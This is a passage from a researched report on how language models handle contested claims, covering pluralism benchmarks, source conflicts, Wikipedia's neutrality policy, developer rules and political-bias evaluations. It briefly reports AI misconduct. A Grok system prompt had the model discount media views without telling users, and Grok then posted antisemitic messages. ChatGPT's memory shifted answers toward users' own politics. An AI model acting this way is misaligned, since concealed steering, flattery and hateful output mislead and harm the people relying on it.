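An assistant can also start from people's opinions instead of documents. Early researchers compiled datasets of controversial questions. In 2023, Wang, Zhu and Yang, in *ControversialQA*, used readers' votes to identify the most controversial answer to each of nearly 10,000 questions, and *DELPHI* (2023) had people label questions from Quora. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) sorted more than 300 topics into controversial ones, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as murder. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), researchers collected web pages on both sides of disputed questions, and ConflictBench reuses them. A fixed list can't include disputes that began after it was compiled.

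More recent tests examine whether an answer presents the different views. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. Assistants in "deep research" mode, which search at length and write long reports, often failed. GPT-5's reports were one-sided on 54.7% of the debate questions, YouChat's on 63.1% and Copilot's on 94.8%. The rule is lenient, since a single statement for the other side is enough to pass. It can also be unfair, because an answer that rightly rejects a false claim would fail if it contained nothing in the claim's favour.

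Most disputes have more than two sides. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They call the set of all reasonable answers to a question the Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it includes every answer in the window.

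Because meeting either condition is enough, a false belief can enter the window just by being popular. The same is true of Stray and colleagues' rule for choosing which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

### Measuring coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a test called OvertonBench. They chose 60 questions that facts alone don't settle. Fifteen were political, and the rest were mostly about everyday life and values, such as "Is piracy theft?" Each of 1,208 Americans then did three things for three of the questions:

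1. They wrote a short answer of their own.
2. They rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on whether they agreed with at least ten other participants' answers.

An algorithm grouped people whose votes tended to agree, and the researchers treated each group as a viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4. Coverage is the fraction of these viewpoints that the answer covers.

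On gun control, the algorithm found six groups. An answer that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a mixed group of about 5% would have coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each group by its size, which gives about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models' answers covered no group.

The average coverage, adjusted for differences between questions, was far below the maximum of 1:

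| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others, so no single model is the most pluralistic. Even if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the overall score rises only to 0.69.

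These low scores don't necessarily mean that the models left out common opinions, because some of the groups are tiny. On gay conversion therapy, Claude's answer covered groups containing 82% of the participants, but its coverage was 0.15. The other 18% were spread over 11 groups, with roughly one person in each, since each question had about 60 participants. The weighted score avoids this problem, but the results are more worrying. Seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, which is what an answer would score if it satisfied only the largest group on every question.

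The ratings also measure how well people feel an answer represents them, not whether it mentions their view. An answer that fairly summarises six views has little space for each, so a participant could reasonably give it a 3. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores from an AI judge told to reward including a person's view within a broader answer. This criterion seems closer to what pluralism means, but the scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

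People may even see a pluralistic answer as biased. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had ratings of political slant from another study for seven models, and those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). With only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

Because surveys are expensive, the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, where 1 would mean the same order, but they calculated it by replacing one model's human ratings at a time and keeping the human ratings of the other seven. If predicted scores replace the human ones for all eight models, the correlation is only about 0.26, mainly because Claude ranks first in Gemini's predictions but seventh in people's ratings. The predicted scores for newer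 models, such as 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, are therefore rough.

Another weakness of coverage is that adding fringe views to an answer never lowers it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also measuring validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support or regard as defensible. If people hold six views on a question and an answer lists eight, including four of the six, its coverage is 4/6 and its validity is 4/8. Coverage and validity are recall and precision applied to viewpoints instead of sentences. To calculate validity automatically, a model has to identify the distinct views in a text, and *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models tend to count too many. They also misread concessions, as in "The tax is costly, but it is worth it."

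Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit discussions for *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They found that models covered fewer viewpoints when the user revealed a belief, which is when the user might benefit most from seeing other views. One peer reviewer objected that the method mostly treats rare and popular views alike. Mundada and colleagues also agreed to acknowledge that Reddit users don't represent the public.

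A survey or discussion forum shows what the public disagrees about, but informed people may agree on the factual questions among these. Documents have an advantage because experts wrote some of them.

### Is disagreement among documents a good sign that a claim is contested?

Documents often contradict each other on questions that nobody disputes. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that searches on a quarter of factual questions produced contradictory evidence, even when the questions were unambiguous. A page may be out of date or contain a typing error.

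Companies sometimes fund research to create disagreement. Tobacco companies did this for decades to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and a program that counted conflicting documents would have labeled the link contested long after the evidence had settled it. A source with an interest in the outcome isn't always wrong. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a company's comparison of its own product with others can contain accurate specifications. But an answer does harm when it presents such a source as independent. The paper proposes checking each page before the model writes its answer, then using the page, adding context, leaving it out or sending it for review. The paper does not test whether this improves answers.

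Copied text creates the opposite problem by making a disputed claim look well supported. If one document supports a claim and one contradicts it, the claim's share in ConflictScore's ratio is 0.5. If eight websites copy the supporting document, the share falls to 0.1, even though there is no new evidence. Copying doesn't affect the count, which needs only one document on each side, but this also means that one unreliable web page can make a settled claim count as conflicted. A better method would group copies together and count independent sources.

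Models are vulnerable to repetition too. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that described the same fictional person, place or thing but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The models generally preferred information from governments to information from newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

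Models don't always point out a conflict, even an obvious one. Schuster and colleagues also ran the test with "Can't be answered" as an option, which was the right choice when the tables had no named source. Llama 3.1 8B gave it an average probability of 1.5%, and Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports a similar weakness. The models it tested were told to ignore untrustworthy sources and admit when they had nothing reliable, but every model failed more than 35% of the time. They did much better on a related task, which suggests they can notice poor sources and still copy from them.

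A search can also miss one side of a dispute altogether. For ConflictBench's disputed questions, researchers found pages on both sides by searching for a "yes" and a "no" version of each question. Most users search once, in their own words, and someone who types "why rent control fails" will mostly find pages arguing that it does. An assistant could search for each important claim and its denial, but it would then also find pages denying settled facts, such as that the Earth is round.

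Disagreement among documents is a poor basis for calling a claim contested until the assistant has checked whether the sources are independent, how credible they are, and whether they disagree about evidence or about values. It should then give the latest figure and its date if the question is about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, but give the main positions and name those who hold them if the question is whether rent control is fair.

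## Do instructions and training make models flag contested claims?

Wikipedia's editors were deciding which claims to state as fact long before language models could write an article. They follow a detailed policy called "neutral point of view", which no group of editors can vote to set aside. Three of its rules concern fact and opinion:

- Don't state opinions as facts. An article should not call genocide evil, but it can report that a named person called it the epitome of human evil.
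- Don't state seriously contested assertions as facts. When reliable sources contradict each other, editors treat the claims as opinions and attribute them.
- Don't state facts as opinions. An article should simply state that the sky is blue, because adding "according to" would make a settled claim look disputed.

The second rule stretches the word "opinion", since who broke a ceasefire is a factual matter even when newspapers disagree about it.

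Editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity with the public, and they usually leave out the views of tiny minorities. They argue about borderline cases on discussion pages, where anyone can read the reasons for a decision. This works best for articles that attract many editors with opposing opinions. Articles with only a few editors are more likely to reflect those editors' biases.

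### Can a model apply Wikipedia's policy?

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) tested whether language models could detect and correct edits that broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The models detected biased edits with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the edits were biased. Some models labeled edits as biased too often and others too rarely, which suggests that they applied different standards of neutrality.

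The models were better at rewriting biased text. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors hadn't, including to grammar. Extra changes can alter a sentence's meaning. Suppose an editor cuts "legendary" from "The legendary singer, according to her sister, left home at 15." A model that also tidies the sentence might drop "according to her sister", which would present the sister's claim as fact.

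Online workers who compared the rewrites judged the models' versions more neutral 70% of the time. They may have been right in some cases, since Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the models sometimes applied the policy more thoroughly than the editors did. But someone comparing two versions of a passage can assess only their tone, and won't notice if both leave out an important objection. Newer models would probably score higher on these tests, although the scores depend on treating the editors' decisions as correct.

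### What do the developers' rules require?

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, on 29 October 2026. The model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A user or developer has to ask for a viewpoint explicitly, and the model should not choose one by guessing what the user would like (林, 2026, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*).

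ChatGPT doesn't seem to follow this rule perfectly. Princeton's study of ChatGPT's memory, which began two days after the revision, found that remembered information moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had already described the Spec as a target for the models' behaviour.

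The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred the model from steering users through selective emphasis or omission, according to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. The rule makes sense as a ban on choosing the emphasis to push an agenda, though no model could obey it literally. Mowshowitz (2026) compared versions of the Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI has probably kept the ban in some form.

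In August 2026 OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This could help with loaded questions, such as "Why can't the police control burglary?"

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the rules that Anthropic uses in training Claude. By default, Claude should use neutral terms where possible, avoid volunteering political opinions, and remain accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and give the best case for most viewpoints on request. Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults, so a campaign group could offer its supporters a version that argues for one side.

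Another aim in the constitution is for people across the political spectrum to "rightly" see Claude as fair. The word "rightly" excludes approval won by a vague answer that hides an inconvenient fact. Stray and colleagues' rule could reward such an answer.

Google has published less detail, but it says it designed Gemini to give multiple perspectives on subjective topics such as politics. In July 2025, one of the system prompts that xAI publishes for Grok instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and said it need not tell the user this. A reader would therefore not know why Grok had discounted a newspaper's view. Another instruction encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

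OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ask their models for balance by default, but in the Swedish study GPT wrote balanced texts much more consistently than Gemini or Claude. This doesn't prove that Claude broke its rules more often, because some of the study's prompts asked for a one-sided text, and Claude's rules allow it to write one on request. A user who asked for a one-sided essay could fairly complain about getting a balanced one.

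### OpenAI's political bias evaluation

Developers also test whether their models follow these rules. OpenAI published its political bias evaluation in October 2025. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that the evaluation used about 500 questions based on US party platforms and culturally prominent issues. Each topic had five wordings, ranging from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative. For example, a charged question about immigration might call border policy cruel or an open invitation to criminals.

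Another model graded the answers for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when there are several legitimate ones
- amplifying the user's political language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The two GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. OpenAI also changed many other things between those models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from training on its rules. OpenAI found that emotionally charged questions were the most likely to produce biased answers, which fits the evidence that models adopt users' framing.

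OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias. Most requests have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be higher. If one request in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased.

The same news story objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and that its evaluation has little to do with seeking the truth. The first objection is a little harsh, since the five faults amount to a working definition. The second is stronger, because an answer could avoid all five faults and still give the wrong unemployment rate.

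### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic published a different kind of test in November 2025. It sends a model two mirrored requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model engaged with both equally well. The pair fails if the model wrote three careful paragraphs for one party and a short list of caveats for the other. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

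*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that the two Claude models Anthropic tested scored 94% and 95%, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as Claude.

A second measure in the test, more relevant to contested claims, records how often a model acknowledges the other side's arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. A model can therefore be very even-handed by Anthropic's main measure and still seldom tell the reader that anyone disagrees. This is partly because many of the prompts ask for one side's case. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want objections in it, but other readers would benefit from knowing that objections exist.

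Using Claude to grade Claude is a weakness, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade 250 prompts. The two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude's stricter grading seems right for this test, because writing a full essay for one party while politely evading the request for the other isn't equal treatment. Still, a score of 95% depends partly on how the grader interprets "even-handed".

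Anthropic also rewards Claude in training for certain traits, including answering so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This aim is reasonable for questions of value, but it can conflict with accuracy when one party denies a fact. If mostly conservatives believed that massive fraud decided an election, an answer that correctly rejected the claim might sound liberal. The constitution's requirement of factual accuracy should take priority in such cases, but a reward for sounding neutral could discourage the accurate answer.

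Before the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic described much the same approach, which is to reward Claude for treating viewpoints with equal depth and rigour.

### What would these tests miss?

Both tests examine politics, mostly American politics, and both look for faults that a grader can see in the answer. Some of the faults described earlier would get past them:

| Fault | Would OpenAI's evaluation catch it? | Would Anthropic's paired prompts catch it? |
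|---|---|---|
| The model volunteers its own opinion on gun control. | Yes | Only if it treats the two sides differently |
| It writes a much better essay for one party than for the other. | Not directly | Yes |
| It states Vondra's praise of NATO as fact. | Only if a test question brings out something similar | No |
| It leaves out that scientists could assess only 29 of the 219 weather events. | Probably not | No |
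| It treats a settled fact as disputed. | Probably not | Not if it does so for both sides |

Slant by emphasis is particularly hard to detect. Suppose someone asks how tariffs have affected the country, and the answer has four sentences on factory jobs and one on prices. Every sentence is true and both sides appear. A grader could detect the slant only by considering which facts the answer could have included, and a grader trained on similar text may favor the same ones. Comparing many answers to the same question, as the Princeton researchers did, can reveal a shift too small for a grader to detect in a single answer.

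Paired prompts can also miss bias, because a model could write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one of them whenever a user asks an ordinary question.

The choice of questions also limits what a test can find. OpenAI drew its topics partly from party platforms, so issues both parties agree on are less likely to appear, even if many economists or foreign governments disagree with the parties. Such a test could miss a third option, as American news coverage did before the 1991 Gulf War. It would also leave out contested claims about diet, medicine and history that no party has a position on.

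### The US government's rule

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two requirements for the models the US government buys. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" means that it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

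The first requirement is a sensible rule for contested factual claims. The second is harder to apply because the order's description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which both involve factual claims. For example, researchers have sent employers matching job applications under different names to see whether applicants with typically Black names get fewer replies. A model that reports the results is answering a factual question, but a company worried about its government contract might still prefer that the model report less.

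The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to put the two requirements into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Sellers have to provide documents such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report bad answers. The guidance relies on disclosure and does not set a minimum score for models. That is wise, given what the existing tests miss, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

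Critics, including the Democratic senator Edward Markey, objected that the government was using its contracts to pressure companies over what their models say. Supporters can reply that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that civil servants need accurate answers from a model as much as anyone. The critics' case is stronger if the order affects what the public sees. The order applies only to government purchases, but Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* suggests that companies' changes in response will probably reach their public products. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", although the timing doesn't show that the order was the reason.

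### Who decides what is contested?

All of these rules depend on someone deciding which claims are contested. Wikipedia's editors look at reliable sources, Stray and colleagues ask the public, and the executive order names one set of ideas as dogma. OpenAI and Anthropic leave much of the decision to the model. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, and Anthropic similarly prefers judgement to strict rules.

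Judgement can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but outsiders can't easily inspect it. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative campaign group, complains that Claude's constitution does little to explain how Claude identifies disinformation or unreliable websites. The group's article relies partly on Claude's own answers about its policies, which are weak evidence of how Claude behaves, but the complaint is fair. Mowshowitz similarly criticises the new Model Spec because he thinks many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

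Human rights are one difficult case. Fisher and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually gave direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to list viewpoints. The written rules on such questions differ too. A Wikipedia article would attribute the judgement that slavery is wrong to those who hold it, however many they are. Claude's present rules allow a direct answer because there is a moral consensus. According to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive" situations*, an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec warned that the model "may remain neutral on topics some consider morally wrong or offensive", but the warning did not specify which topics.

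Anthropic's approach avoids false balance about slavery, but it is harder to apply to the freedom to change one's religion, another right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because whether there is a moral consensus on it depends on whom one counts. Most people in Sweden would consider this right as settled as the wrongness of slavery. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Declaration in 1948, partly because of this right, and some countries still punish people who leave Islam.

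An assistant can avoid much of this problem by describing the disagreement instead of deciding whether to label the topic "contested". It could answer that international human rights law protects the freedom to change religion, that some governments reject this freedom, and that religious scholars disagree about it. A reader can check each of these factual claims, and users in Stockholm and Riyadh could get the same answer.

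The developer may also have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic is right to tell Claude to treat a dispute over export controls like any other political topic, especially since the company has campaigned on the subject. But Anthropic wrote the instruction, trained the model and designed the test of its even-handedness. Wikipedia's editors have opinions too, but anyone can read their arguments and challenge their decisions. Developers could copy this by publishing lists of the claims they train their models to treat as settled, with the evidence for each claim and the reasons for adding or removing any.
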